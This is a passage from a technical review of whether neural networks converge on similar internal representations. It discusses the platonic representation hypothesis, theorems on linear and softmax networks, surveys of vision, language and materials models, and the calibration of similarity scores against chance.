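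Huh and colleagues can reply that their three causes work together. Larger networks trained on more data have lower error, and with enough data the only error left should be the part that no model could remove. They infer that the set of solutions would then be very small. The prediction therefore applies only to networks that succeed at the task. That is reasonable, but it means that convergence should follow performance on the task, not the task's difficulty. Yamins and Nayebi include this condition in their definition of difficulty, which is the smallest number of nonlinear units a network needs to keep its error below a stated level, so the same task requires fewer units when more error is allowed.

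### Natural abstractions

*Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) makes a related argument about the physical world. It proposes that the information relevant far away from most systems is much smaller than a full description of them, that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same ones. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) illustrates the idea with a mouse fleeing a cat. The mouse could never predict the effects of each hair's movement, so it does well to ignore the hairs and track the cat's position and direction. Other animals with quite different aims would do well to track the same things.

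Wentworth proposes redundancy as the explanation. We can estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but we can't recover the velocity of one atom from a distant patch. Information that appears in many places is available to many observers, but most information appears in only a few.

Chan, Lang and Jenner separate two claims that people tend to conflate. The first is that different systems draw on the same small pool of information, and the second is that this pool divides into the same discrete concepts. A system could track a gear's speed and its temperature, or it could track some weighted sum of the two. The weighted sum is just as redundant, so redundancy alone does not explain why anyone should use speed and temperature as separate concepts. For neural networks, this is the difference between sharing information and sharing a geometry. Chan, Lang and Jenner also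 caution that larger systems may track things in more detail than human minds can handle.

Their verdict on the theory is mixed. They wrote out a full proof of one result, the telephone theorem. It concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, like a message passed from person to person. Information about the start of the chain can never increase along the way, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Beyond that point almost all the remaining information is passed on intact. The theorem describes which information survives over a distance, but showing that a trained network learns that information would take a further argument. Other steps had only informal proofs. Wentworth told them that one proof, of a conjecture about the mathematical form of the probabilities involved, was wrong, and that he thought the conjecture itself was 80 per cent likely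 to be false. They also complained that, nearly two years after he announced the project, it had still not had a major empirical test.

### Whether this conflicts with Simon's clocks

Simon used the environment to predict behaviour, while Cao and Yamins use it to predict the mechanism. The two uses are compatible. Simon's clocks run on falling weights or on batteries, so they differ in what Cao and Yamins would call the type of architecture, and the contravariance principle does not apply across types. Telling the time on land is also easy compared with vision, and the principle predicts many solutions for easy goals.

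Yamins and Nayebi also describe similarity at a different level than Simon does. They accept that many weight settings can carry out the same computation. Two networks with different weights could match in every way the theory requires and still count as different inner environments in Simon's sense.

Simon's argument still conflicts with the platonic representation hypothesis, because Huh and colleagues do not require the architecture to stay fixed. Whether neural networks are like Simon's birds and airplanes depends partly on how much their architectures differ. Networks that all consist of layers of weighted sums may have much more in common than feathers and aluminium do.

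## Mathematical results on when performance fixes internals

For simple enough networks, mathematicians can determine exactly whether good performance forces a network to have particular internals. The simplest useful case is a linear network, which leaves out the function f, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Stacking these layers adds nothing to what the network can compute, since a product of matrices is another matrix. But a linear network still has hidden activations, and theorists can work out every set of weights that solves a given task.

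### A linear network and an elephant

Suppose a network receives two numbers and must output their sum and their difference. It has one hidden layer, so its output for an input x is W2W1x. One solution copies the two numbers into the hidden layer and does the arithmetic afterwards. With a semicolon between the rows of each matrix, its weights are

W1 = [1 0; 0 1] and W2 = [1 1; 1 −1]

Since the next layer can undo any invertible change to a layer's activations, we can insert Q = [1 3; 0 1] and its inverse, Q⁻¹ = [1 −3; 0 1], between the layers:

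(W2Q⁻¹)(QW1) = W2W1

The new network has weights QW1 = [1 3; 0 1] and W2Q⁻¹ = [1 −2; 1 −4], and its hidden activations are different.

| Input | Hidden activations, original network | Hidden activations, new network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |

The hidden representation of (1, 0) is closer to that of (1, 1) than to that of (0, 1) in the original network, but closer to that of (0, 1) in the new one. Every invertible Q gives another perfect solution, so perfect performance on this task determines the function but not the distances between hidden representations, or even which ones are nearest to each other.

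Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived formulas for every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network whose hidden layer is not a bottleneck. The hidden layer has even more freedom than Q suggests, because spare hidden units can also carry parts of the input irrelevant to the task, as long as W2 cancels them. To show this, they took a task of placing items in a hierarchy of categories and picked an optimal solution whose hidden representations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant.

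They then did something similar to a nonlinear network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the label it predicted for any training image, although its exact outputs could change. They also scrambled the network's table of similarities using only changes that preserve every output exactly, such as adding hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero.

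Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an elephant pattern. The digit network grouped its images sensibly before anyone altered it, and the analysis deliberately ignores how a network reaches its solution. So if trained networks have orderly internals, good performance alone cannot be the reason.

Braun and colleagues therefore looked for further requirements that would narrow the choice. Low error on new data does not narrow it, and robustness to input noise doesn't either, because such noise passes through the product W2W1, which is the same in both networks above.

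Noise in the weights does narrow the set of solutions. The hidden activations multiply any error in W2, and W2 multiplies any error in W1, so noise adds little error only if the activations and W2 are both small. With suitably scaled noise, the part of the extra error that depends on the choice of solution is proportional to the sum of the squared hidden activations plus the sum of the squared entries of W2. For the three inputs in the table, this total is 4 + 4 = 8 in the original network and 28 + 22 = 50 in the new one. The lowest possible total is about 7.7, and all the solutions that reach it have the same distances between their hidden representations.

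Training methods that favour small weights push networks roughly in this direction. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures may explain some of the similarity between networks, and between networks and brains. They regard this tendency as a bias of particular systems, not a general principle.

### What the training procedure selects

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure, uses a few randomly chosen examples for each small step. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) argue in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* that the randomness and finite size of these steps can lead training to one geometry among all the perfect solutions.

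They consider two linear networks that may differ in width, depth and starting weights. Each sits between two matrices that never change, which stand for the rest of a larger network. Both learn the same noisy targets, but each receives the inputs through a different invertible transformation, which stands for a different modality. Both must be wide enough to compute the target function. Instead of following training step by step, Ziyin and Chuang use an established approximation, on which stochastic gradient descent minimises

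average error + step size × average squared gradient

The gradient measures how strongly the error responds to a small change in each weight. When the step size is very small, the second term only selects among solutions that have the lowest possible error.

The main step of the proof shows that this tie-break removes the freedom that Q represented. If we stretch a hidden representation by a factor s along one direction and shrink the next layer's weights to compensate, the gradient for the weights before that layer shrinks by the same factor, and the gradient for the weights after it grows. The part of the squared gradient that changes has the form

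p/s² + q × s²

where p and q are positive, and it is lowest only at s⁴ = p/q. Working through every direction and every layer gives equations whose solution does not depend on the surrounding matrices or on how the inputs were transformed. Every layer of one network then matches every layer of the other, apart from rotation and overall scale, so their CKA is 1.

This is a proof of perfect convergence, but the training procedure produces the agreement, not the task or any of the three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed. All the tied solutions compute the same function with the same capacity, and almost all of them are unaligned. The proof identifies the solutions that minimise the modified loss but does not show that stochastic gradient descent reaches them.

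Ziyin and Chuang list six things that break the alignment. Some are unsurprising, such as training that stalls at a poor solution, or data that gives each network features the other lacks. Others are harder to reconcile with the platonic hypothesis. Transforming the targets instead of the inputs changes the representations. With infinitesimally small training steps, the starting weights permanently affect the representations, so the seed matters again.

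Weight decay also breaks the alignment, even though small weights helped fix the geometry in the study with the elephant. This happens because weight decay makes every layer undo an equal share of the transformation of the inputs, so part of it remains in the early layers. Under weight decay, two networks of the same depth can agree if they receive the same inputs, but not if they receive them in different forms. A preference for simple weights could therefore make image networks resemble one another without making them resemble text networks.

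Shi and colleagues prove two related results for a linear autoencoder, a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. When training uses infinitesimal steps and no weight decay, two networks with different random starting weights almost surely have a CKA below 1, and the upper bound on the probability that their CKA is close to 1 does not rise with more data. With weight decay, all the best solutions for a given set of examples have the same distances between the examples' internal representations. Preregistered tests confirmed the main predictions in the autoencoder, but several of them were wrong for trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions.

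The training objective also affects how far networks converge. Contrastive training, which comes in several versions, teaches a network to give similar representations to items that occur together. In a small mathematical model of it, Shi and colleagues show that two networks trained with different versions come to rank all distances in the same order but disagree on their sizes. In one setting of the model, squared distances of 1 and 2 in one network are about 1.26 and 1.73 in the other. The two networks have the same nearest neighbours, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they see. So even when both networks learn the same data source perfectly, a difference in objective can leave them agreeing only on neighbourhoods and distance rankings.

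### Very wide networks

Wide networks can have similar internals without any training. Suppose an untrained layer has m units, each with its own random weights. If we multiply each unit's activations on two inputs, the m products are independent, so by the law of large numbers their average approaches a value that depends on the inputs and the distribution of the starting weights, but not on the seed. The random variation in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so it is ten times smaller in a layer of 10,000 units than in a layer of 100. Since CKA is computed from these averages, two very wide untrained networks of the same architecture will score close to 1, although no unit in one corresponds to any unit in the other.

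In one well-known version of this limit, training hardly changes the hidden activations. The network then behaves like kernel regression, a method that makes predictions from a fixed table of similarities among inputs. The architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine the geometry before training begins, so neither the seed nor the task affects it. If an experiment finds that wider networks are more alike, this averaging could be the cause.

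Ziyin and Chuang doubt that this limit describes real training. It takes the step size to zero before taking training time to infinity, which removes the effect of finite steps that their own theorem depends on. Taking the limits in the opposite order gives a different solution, and they consider that order closer to practice.

### Networks with the same output probabilities

Most language models and image classifiers end in the same way. The network computes a list of numbers f(x) in its last hidden layer and has another list g(y) for each possible output y, such as a word or a label. The probability of y is

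p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove that if two such networks give exactly the same probabilities for every input, then f in one network is an invertible linear transformation of f in the other. They also require the outputs to be diverse enough. If f(x) has M entries, there must be at least M + 1 possible outputs, and the differences between their g lists must point in M independent directions.

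The proof takes the ratio of two probabilities, which cancels the sum:

log [p(A | x) / p(B | x)] = (g(A) − g(B))·f(x)

For example, suppose f(x) has two entries and the next word is "tea", "coffee" or "soup" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The log probability ratios of tea to coffee and tea to soup are 0.69 and 1.79, which gives two linear equations for the entries of f(x). Another network with the same probabilities has its own g, but the right-hand sides of its equations are also 0.69 and 1.79. Combining the two networks' equations gives f in one network as a matrix times f in the other. The matrix is the same for every input because it depends only on the two versions of g.

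This theorem has much weaker consequences than the alignment in linear networks. The matrix can be any invertible one, so distances and neighbours can differ as much as they did when we inserted Q. Any quantity that a weighted sum can read from one network's last layer can also be read this way from the other's, and a small connecting layer like those used in model stitching could translate between the two. The proof does not cover earlier layers.

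Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on about 2,000 sentences. On a score designed to detect linear relationships, the models' last layers were more alike than three sets of earlier layers. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they differ in width and don't give identical probabilities. The comparison supports only the looser idea that the last layers of similar language models are closer to being linearly related than earlier layers are.

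Real networks never have exactly equal outputs, and nearly equal outputs do not guarantee linearly related representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove this in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* They measure the difference between two networks' outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)] over outputs drawn from the first network, which is zero only when the probabilities are identical. For any positive bound, however small, they construct two networks whose divergence is below it but whose representations are far from linearly related.

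Four labels are enough for a version of their construction. Network A places its lists g for dog, wolf, lorry and cat in that order around a circle, a quarter turn apart, and f(x) always points at the correct label. Network B is the same except that wolf and lorry swap places. No linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other, because linear transformations keep opposite points opposite, and dog is opposite lorry in A but opposite wolf in B.

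If every list has length 1, both networks give a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.53 of being a dog. But A gives wolf a probability of 0.20 while B gives it 0.07, and the divergence is 0.12. Increasing the length of the lists g to 10, with f unchanged, raises the probability of dog to 0.9999 in both networks and reduces the divergence to below 0.0005. The networks are now more accurate and their outputs more similar, but their representations differ exactly as much as before.

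When each training input has one correct label, two networks can therefore come as close as we like to a perfect score and still have dissimilar representations. Nielsen and colleagues found substantially dissimilar representations in some networks that classified small photographs about equally well. They also defined a distance that is stricter than the KL divergence because it gives heavy weight to disagreement about very unlikely outputs. It is based on how the logarithms of the probabilities vary, and they proved that when it is small, the representations must be close to linearly related.

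Predicting text may constrain a network more than labelling photographs does, since most passages have several reasonable continuations and a network loses accuracy if it misjudges their relative odds. But only a few words are at all likely after most phrases, while f(x) has 768 entries even in the smallest GPT-2. Most of the ratios in the proof therefore involve words so improbable that errors in those ratios barely reduce the network's accuracy.

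### What a competent agent must encode

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue goals over many steps. It defines an agent as a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must see which state it is in and choose its actions without randomness.

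Goals are sequences of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and the depth n is the length of the longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

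The proof extracts the estimate from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.7. We give the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open on at most 60 of 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then have the door open on more than 60. A competent robot presses the blue button. If we raise the threshold from 60 to 80, it presses the red one. The threshold at which it switches is close to 70, and dividing that by 100 gives the estimate.

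This goal has depth 201, since each push counts as two sub-goals and the button as one. For a robot with δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.05. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.01, as large as the probability itself, so a competent agent may ignore rare events entirely.

The bound tightens as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues tested this in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered probabilities fell as the agents handled longer goals. Long goals are essential because an agent that only has to bring about the right next state may reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it is perfect.

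*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to environments the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose at random. For random agents, δ must be below one half. A robot that tossed a coin between the buttons would win each bet half the time, which is at least half the best possible chance, but its choices would carry no information about the door.

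Neither version of the theorem involves the agent's activations. A table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the assumptions as well as a neural network would, and one could calculate the same probabilities from it. Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem does not establish how an agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it. Recovering the environment from behaviour reverses Simon's method of predicting an artifact's behaviour from its environment, but it also doesn't require examining the internals.

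### A function, a linear class or recoverable information

Each theorem fixes something different.

| Result | Condition | What it fixes | What stays free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal two-layer linear networks (Braun and colleagues) | Lowest error on the training data | The function on those data | Nearly all the hidden geometry |
| The same networks under noise | Least sensitivity to noise in the weights | Distances in the hidden layer | Rotation and reflection |
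| Deep linear networks (Ziyin and Chuang) | Lowest modified loss, same targets | Distances in every layer, up to scale | Rotation |
| Very wide networks in the kernel limit | Same architecture and distribution of starting weights | Distances, whatever the task | Individual units |
| Roeder and colleagues | Identical output probabilities | The linear class of the last layer | Distances, and all earlier layers |
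| Nielsen and colleagues | Small KL divergence | Not even the linear class | Almost everything in the last layer |
| Richens and colleagues | Competence at long goals | Information recoverable from behaviour | How the agent stores and uses it |

Only the agent theorem includes capability directly, with n rising and δ falling as the agent improves. The theorem supports predictive irrelevance more than convergence, because agents with unrelated internals satisfy it equally well. The conditions that fix distances are robustness to noise, a particular way of training, or great width, and a network can meet any of them even on an easy task.

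The theorem about output probabilities could still connect capability with internals. If better networks all approach the true probabilities of their data, their outputs also approach one another. The circle of four labels shows that closeness in KL divergence is not enough, so for the argument to hold, the networks must also agree about outputs that hardly ever occur.

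## Surveys of models trained on one kind of data

The theorems concern networks simpler than the ones people use, or networks that meet conditions no real network meets exactly. Another approach is to collect trained models, measure how similar each pair's internals are, and check whether the more capable models are more alike. This is easiest when all the models take the same kind of input, because they can all be given exactly the same inputs.

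### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues collected 78 networks that process images. Seventeen were vision transformers, which treat a picture as a sequence of patches. They ranged in size from tiny to giant and had different training objectives, such as sorting photographs into categories, filling in hidden patches or matching pictures to captions. The other 61 were residual networks, an older design. One of these had random, untrained weights, and the other 60 had learned by contrastive training, mostly on different collections of images.

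Huh and colleagues measured capability with 19 image-sorting tasks from a standard benchmark. For each task, they trained a simple program to read the answer from a network's activations. A network counted as solving a task if it did at least 80 per cent as well as the best of the 78 networks. This measures breadth as much as skill, since a network that excelled at two tasks but did poorly on the rest would rank low. The researchers then grouped the networks by their performance on the benchmark and calculated the average mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group, using ten neighbours and 1,000 photographs of places.

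The groups that solved more tasks had higher scores. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* summarizes this as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way." Huh and colleagues plot the group averages but give no number for the difference, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the trend than for its size. The scores are raw, but calibrating them would probably change little. For each photograph, two unrelated networks share on average about 0.1 neighbours out of ten (10 × 10/999), which gives a score of 0.01 regardless of the networks' width, as long as each contributes a single layer. The choice of measure matters more, because the trend that Huh and colleagues found with CKA was weak within a single modality too.

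A more serious problem is that the groups differed in more than capability. The 60 contrastive networks differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic. Networks trained on artificial patterns probably did badly on the benchmark, and their training would also have done little to make them arrange photographs of kitchens and beaches in the same way as one another. The trend could then arise because the stronger networks had all been trained on photographs. Huh and colleagues might reply that they predict this, since photographs are records of one world. But then the shared source of data explains the similarity, and we still don't know whether capability adds anything. To find out, we would have to compare strong and weak networks trained on the same photographs.

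*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports the same trend in vision models: those that generalise better are more similar to one another and to a reference model chosen only for its performance. The trend is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one collection of 78 networks, but this result doesn't separate capability from training data either.

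### Models of matter

Chemists and materials scientists use neural networks called interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them. These are useful for testing convergence because physics determines the correct answer and the error is easy to measure. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, including interatomic potentials, models that read molecules as strings of characters, protein models, and three general language models.

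Their main score, CKNNA, is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items that are close neighbours in both models. They used 25 neighbours out of 50,000 structures, and the ranking of model pairs changed little when they raised that number to as many as 2,500. They did not correct the scores for chance.

For crystals and other materials, the reference was the most accurate model, UMA Medium. Models with a lower energy error had representations closer to UMA Medium's. This also held within families of models. For example, one family had models with about 31, 87 and 154 million weights, and the larger, more accurate ones were closer to the reference. This comparison holds the design and training data fixed, which the survey of vision models did not do. However, size and accuracy still rise together, and the reference is the largest of the interatomic potentials, with about 1.4 billion weights.

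Training data could explain much of the trend across families. The test materials came from OMat24, a collection that was part of the training data for UMA Medium and many of the other models. A model trained on OMat24 would be expected both to predict these energies well and to resemble UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues also found that data mattered more than design on familiar materials. Two models of different designs that had both trained on OMat24 were more alike than two models of the same design trained on different collections.

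On small molecules, where the survey used a different reference model, MACE-OFF was a clear exception. It predicted the energies well but did not resemble the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it is too specialised, and they point out that the reference model does much better on a broader chemical benchmark, which is reasonable evidence about MACE-OFF. The training data might also explain the difference, because MACE-OFF learned from molecules while most of the other potentials learned from materials. Edamadaka and colleagues also propose calling a model "foundational" only if it performs well and resembles other strong models. Under that definition, a capable model with unusual internals would automatically fail, and the similarity among the models that passed would follow from the definition instead of being a discovery.

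Unfamiliar inputs reversed the pattern. Edamadaka and colleagues tested the models on larger and more complex molecules, which few of them had been trained on. Nearly all the models predicted the energies badly, yet their representations were more alike than on familiar materials, according to measures that compare the whole representation space. CKNNA, which compares only close neighbours, showed less agreement. Similarity between models now depended on their architecture rather than their training data. The researchers conclude that the representations had collapsed into a form that left out important chemical information. Networks can therefore have similar representations because they all miss the same information.

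The survey also found that models that read a molecule as a string partly resembled models that receive the positions of its atoms. The molecules in this test were close to their most stable shapes, so the string carried most of the relevant information.

In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues looked for the same trend in models of galaxies. They used mutual nearest neighbours to compare models on telescope images and spectra, and found that alignment generally rose with capacity. Capacity refers to size, so this supports a trend with size more directly than one with capability.

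### Language models of different families

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 language models, including versions of GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They used RSA with a rank correlation, which averages zero for unrelated models and so needs little correction for chance. On sentences from web pages, the average score over pairs of models was about 0.53. When they gave extra weight to pairs of sentences that were close together in at least one of the two models, the score fell to about 0.10 with neighbourhoods of 0.5 per cent of the sentences and to about 0.31 with neighbourhoods of 20 per cent.

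These low scores are compatible with a high mutual nearest-neighbour score, which ignores the order of distances within a neighbourhood. A correlation also often falls when it covers only a narrow range of values, because small errors can then change the order. Wu and Khosla note that their result compares near and far pairs within the same models, so it does not show whether more capable language models are more alike.

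In other tests, the models' agreement was 0.31 even on lists of invented words, which have no sentence structure and almost no meaning. It was about 0.48 on real sentences in which one word had been replaced by an invented one. Part of the agreement must therefore come from something other than understanding, perhaps the spelling or length of the input. Another test reversed the roles in one model's sentences, so that "The president advised the doctor" became "The doctor advised the president". Agreement hardly changed, whereas adding or removing a negation reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18. A competent reader has to know who advised whom, but two models could score well on this measure without sharing whatever lets them work that out.

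Other comparisons do involve capability. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that the more closely a language model's arrangement of concepts matches that of LLaMA3-70B, a large model from Meta, the better the model does on other tasks. Like the survey of interatomic potentials, this uses one strong model as a reference, and resemblance to a reference is weaker evidence than resemblance among the models themselves. Suppose models A and B each have an RSA score of 0.7 with the reference. Their score with each other could be as low as

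0.7 × 0.7 − (1 − 0.7²) = −0.02

so they might have nothing in common. If each scored 0.9 with the reference, their score with each other would have to be at least 0.62. Approaching a reference guarantees convergence only when the models get very close to it.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares the distances between emotions in several models' representations. The most similar pair from different releases was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, with a similarity score of 0.919. These models share a lineage, and the paper describes them as looking like one model at two scales. A small Gemma model from Google averaged only 0.575 with five others, which fits the idea that weaker models are less alike. But among the models the paper classes as mature, adding ones with 7 billion weights or more did not raise or lower the scores, so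 in this sample similarity stopped rising with size once models reached that standard.

### Shared data, designs and goals

Strong models are often made in similar ways. Huh and colleagues say that AI systems are becoming more homogeneous in both architecture and capability, so a survey of recent models cannot easily separate their effects. They also discuss a "sociological bias" among researchers, who often set out to imitate human reasoning. This could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Designs also succeed partly because they run well on the available chips. Huh and colleagues list these as limitations but do not estimate how much of the similarity between models these factors explain.

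Models' training data overlap too. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, point out that several well-known language models were trained on parts of Common Crawl, a very large collection of web pages. In one experiment, they trained pairs of small networks on the same categories and varied the share of training examples that the two networks had in common. In nearly all the image and text models they tried, more overlap in the data went with more similar representations, as measured mainly by CKA.

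Changing the task without changing the data is harder, because new categories usually bring new examples. Li and colleagues made images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit, then changed only the labels. At first, one network might learn to name the shape while its partner learned to name the digit. Next, the two tasks shared one feature, with one network naming the shape and digit and the other the shape and colour. Finally, both networks had to name all three. Similarity between the networks tended to rise as their tasks overlapped more, and across the experiments it was highest when both tasks and data overlapped.

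This supports the claim that shared tasks make internals more alike, even when the images are the same. But the tasks also became harder as they overlapped. Naming the shape means choosing among 8 categories, while naming the shape, digit and colour means choosing among 800. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of sharing a task from the effect of task difficulty, which Cao and Yamins emphasise. The networks were also far smaller than the models in the surveys, so the relative influence of data and task could be different at that scale.

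In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner and Lam (2026) broke down the similarities among objects in each of 162 vision models into a small number of dimensions. Each dimension gives every object a score of zero or more, and one might, for example, give high scores to animals. They then counted how often each dimension reappeared in other models. Some dimensions were common to many models and others appeared in only a few, but architecture, objective, training data, size and performance did not explain which ones became common.

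This counts against a simple link between capability and shared internals, and equally against the idea that one shared factor produces the similarity. It doesn't rule out a factor that all 162 models share, because comparing models can only detect the effect of something that differs between them. For instance, if nearly all of them learned from photographs that people chose to take, that could make certain dimensions common without producing differences between models.

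## Surveys comparing vision models with language models

A model trained only on images and a model trained only on text share no training examples, so comparing them avoids some of the complications of surveys within a single modality. If the two models still represent the same things in similar ways, the similarity is more likely to come from the world that the images and text describe. Such comparisons are the main evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis, and four groups of researchers re-examined them in 2026.

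### Images and their captions

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model. They then calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score with ten neighbours, treating each image and its caption as one item. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the best match.

The language models came from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) in several sizes. Huh and colleagues measured their capability by how well they predicted web text. Better language models had internals more similar to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also had internals more similar to those of the language models. Language models whose internals were more similar to those of DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without labels, also did better on tests of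 common sense and school mathematics.

CLIP models, which learn from images and captions together, agreed more with the language models, as one would expect. But this agreement fell after further training to classify photographs.

Even the highest scores were low, at about 0.16, which means that fewer than two of every ten neighbours matched. Chance would give only about 0.1 in every ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 shows strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

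They do offer a mathematical reason to expect agreement. Imagine a world of separate events, and a network that learns which events tend to occur close together. Under some common training objectives, multiplying its representations of events a and b entry by entry and adding up gives

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + a constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two events occur together. If forks and knives each appear in 1 per cent of scenes and appear together in 0.5 per cent, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is 3.9. A network that sees pictures of the scenes and a network that reads descriptions of them should both arrive at 3.9 plus a constant. As a check, Huh and colleagues worked out distances between colours from what occurs together in images and from what occurs together in text, and the two arrangements were roughly the same.

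The argument requires every event to have exactly one picture and one description, with nothing lost in either. Real captions leave out most of what is in an image, and a photograph cannot convey a belief in freedom of speech. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that the information two inputs share limits how far their representations can agree. They tested this by comparing very detailed captions with versions that a language model had shortened. The models' representations agreed more when the captions were more detailed, so at least some of the gap between 0.16 and 1 comes from the captions.

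### Why larger models score higher by chance

A harder problem is that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues trace this to two causes.

One is width. Take one unit from each of two unrelated networks and calculate their correlation over n items. It will rarely be exactly zero, and its square will average 1/(n − 1). CKA in effect adds up such terms for every pairing of a unit in one network with a unit in the other. If the layers have d₁ and d₂ units, the expected total is

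d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1)

CKA then divides by a term for each network that grows roughly as the square root of its width. If both layers have d units and d is small compared with n, unrelated networks therefore score about d/n. For random activations of any width, the score is close to d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.16 for layers of 192 units and 0.89 for layers of 8,192 units. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but wide models still score higher by chance than narrow ones. The neighbour score's chance level does not depend on width.

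The other cause is depth, which matters because researchers usually report the best-matching pair of layers. Two models with two layers each have 4 pairs of layers to compare, while two models with 128 layers each have 16,384. The highest of 16,384 chance scores will normally be higher than the highest of 4. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected best chance score is at most

μ + C × σ × √(log M)

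where M is the number of pairs, μ and σ describe the average and spread of the chance scores, and C is a constant. Going from 4 pairs to 16,384 raises the square root from about 1.2 to 3.1. This is only an upper limit, and neighbouring layers resemble each other, which makes the search smaller than it looks. But when Gröger and colleagues simulated models with random activations, the best CKA score was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two.

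### Shuffling the captions

Their remedy, calibration, measures the chance score directly. They shuffle the captions so that the images no longer go with the right ones, calculate the score again, and repeat this many times (200 in their simulations). The threshold τ is the score that shuffled captions exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the score is below τ. A CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.50 if the threshold is 0.20, but only 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50. To correct for the search over layers, they repeat the whole search on each shuffled set and keep its best score. Calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best one does not remove the inflation.

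Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of image and caption data as the 2024 experiment. They calculated how closely each score followed the language model's capability.

| Score | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how far apart two sets of points remain after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
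| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA (CKA restricted to close neighbours) | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Huh and colleagues used the neighbour score, so their main result still holds after the correction. The correction does more to weaken the claim that models converge in their overall geometry. A correlation of 0.45 remains, but Gröger and colleagues see no systematic rise with size in the calibrated CKA scores.

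They also tested whether models agree on the distances between close neighbours, using a version of CKA that gives weight only to items very near each other. After calibration, this measure showed no agreement. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together but not on how close they are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, because Aristotle wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the platonic hypothesis, which covers all the distances.

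The same pattern appeared with video. Gröger and colleagues paired language models with four sizes of VideoMAE, a model that learns from video clips. Calibrated CKA showed no trend. The neighbour score rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two largest video models. This suggests that the weaker member of a pair limits the agreement.

Shi and colleagues object to how the calibration handles layers. The best shuffled score comes from the layers with the highest chance level, which need not be the layers that match best when the captions are in the right order. Suppose the best real score rises from 0.40 in a small model to 0.45 in a large one, while the threshold set by the shuffled scores rises from 0.10 to 0.25. The calibrated score then falls from 0.33 to 0.27. For the LLaMA family, calibration changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could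 predict the drop from each model's features alone. When they compared one fixed layer, either middle or final, the trend in calibrated CKA stayed positive. These results are a good reason to doubt that calibration has ruled out global convergence, but they are much weaker evidence that global convergence is happening.

### Fifteen million images

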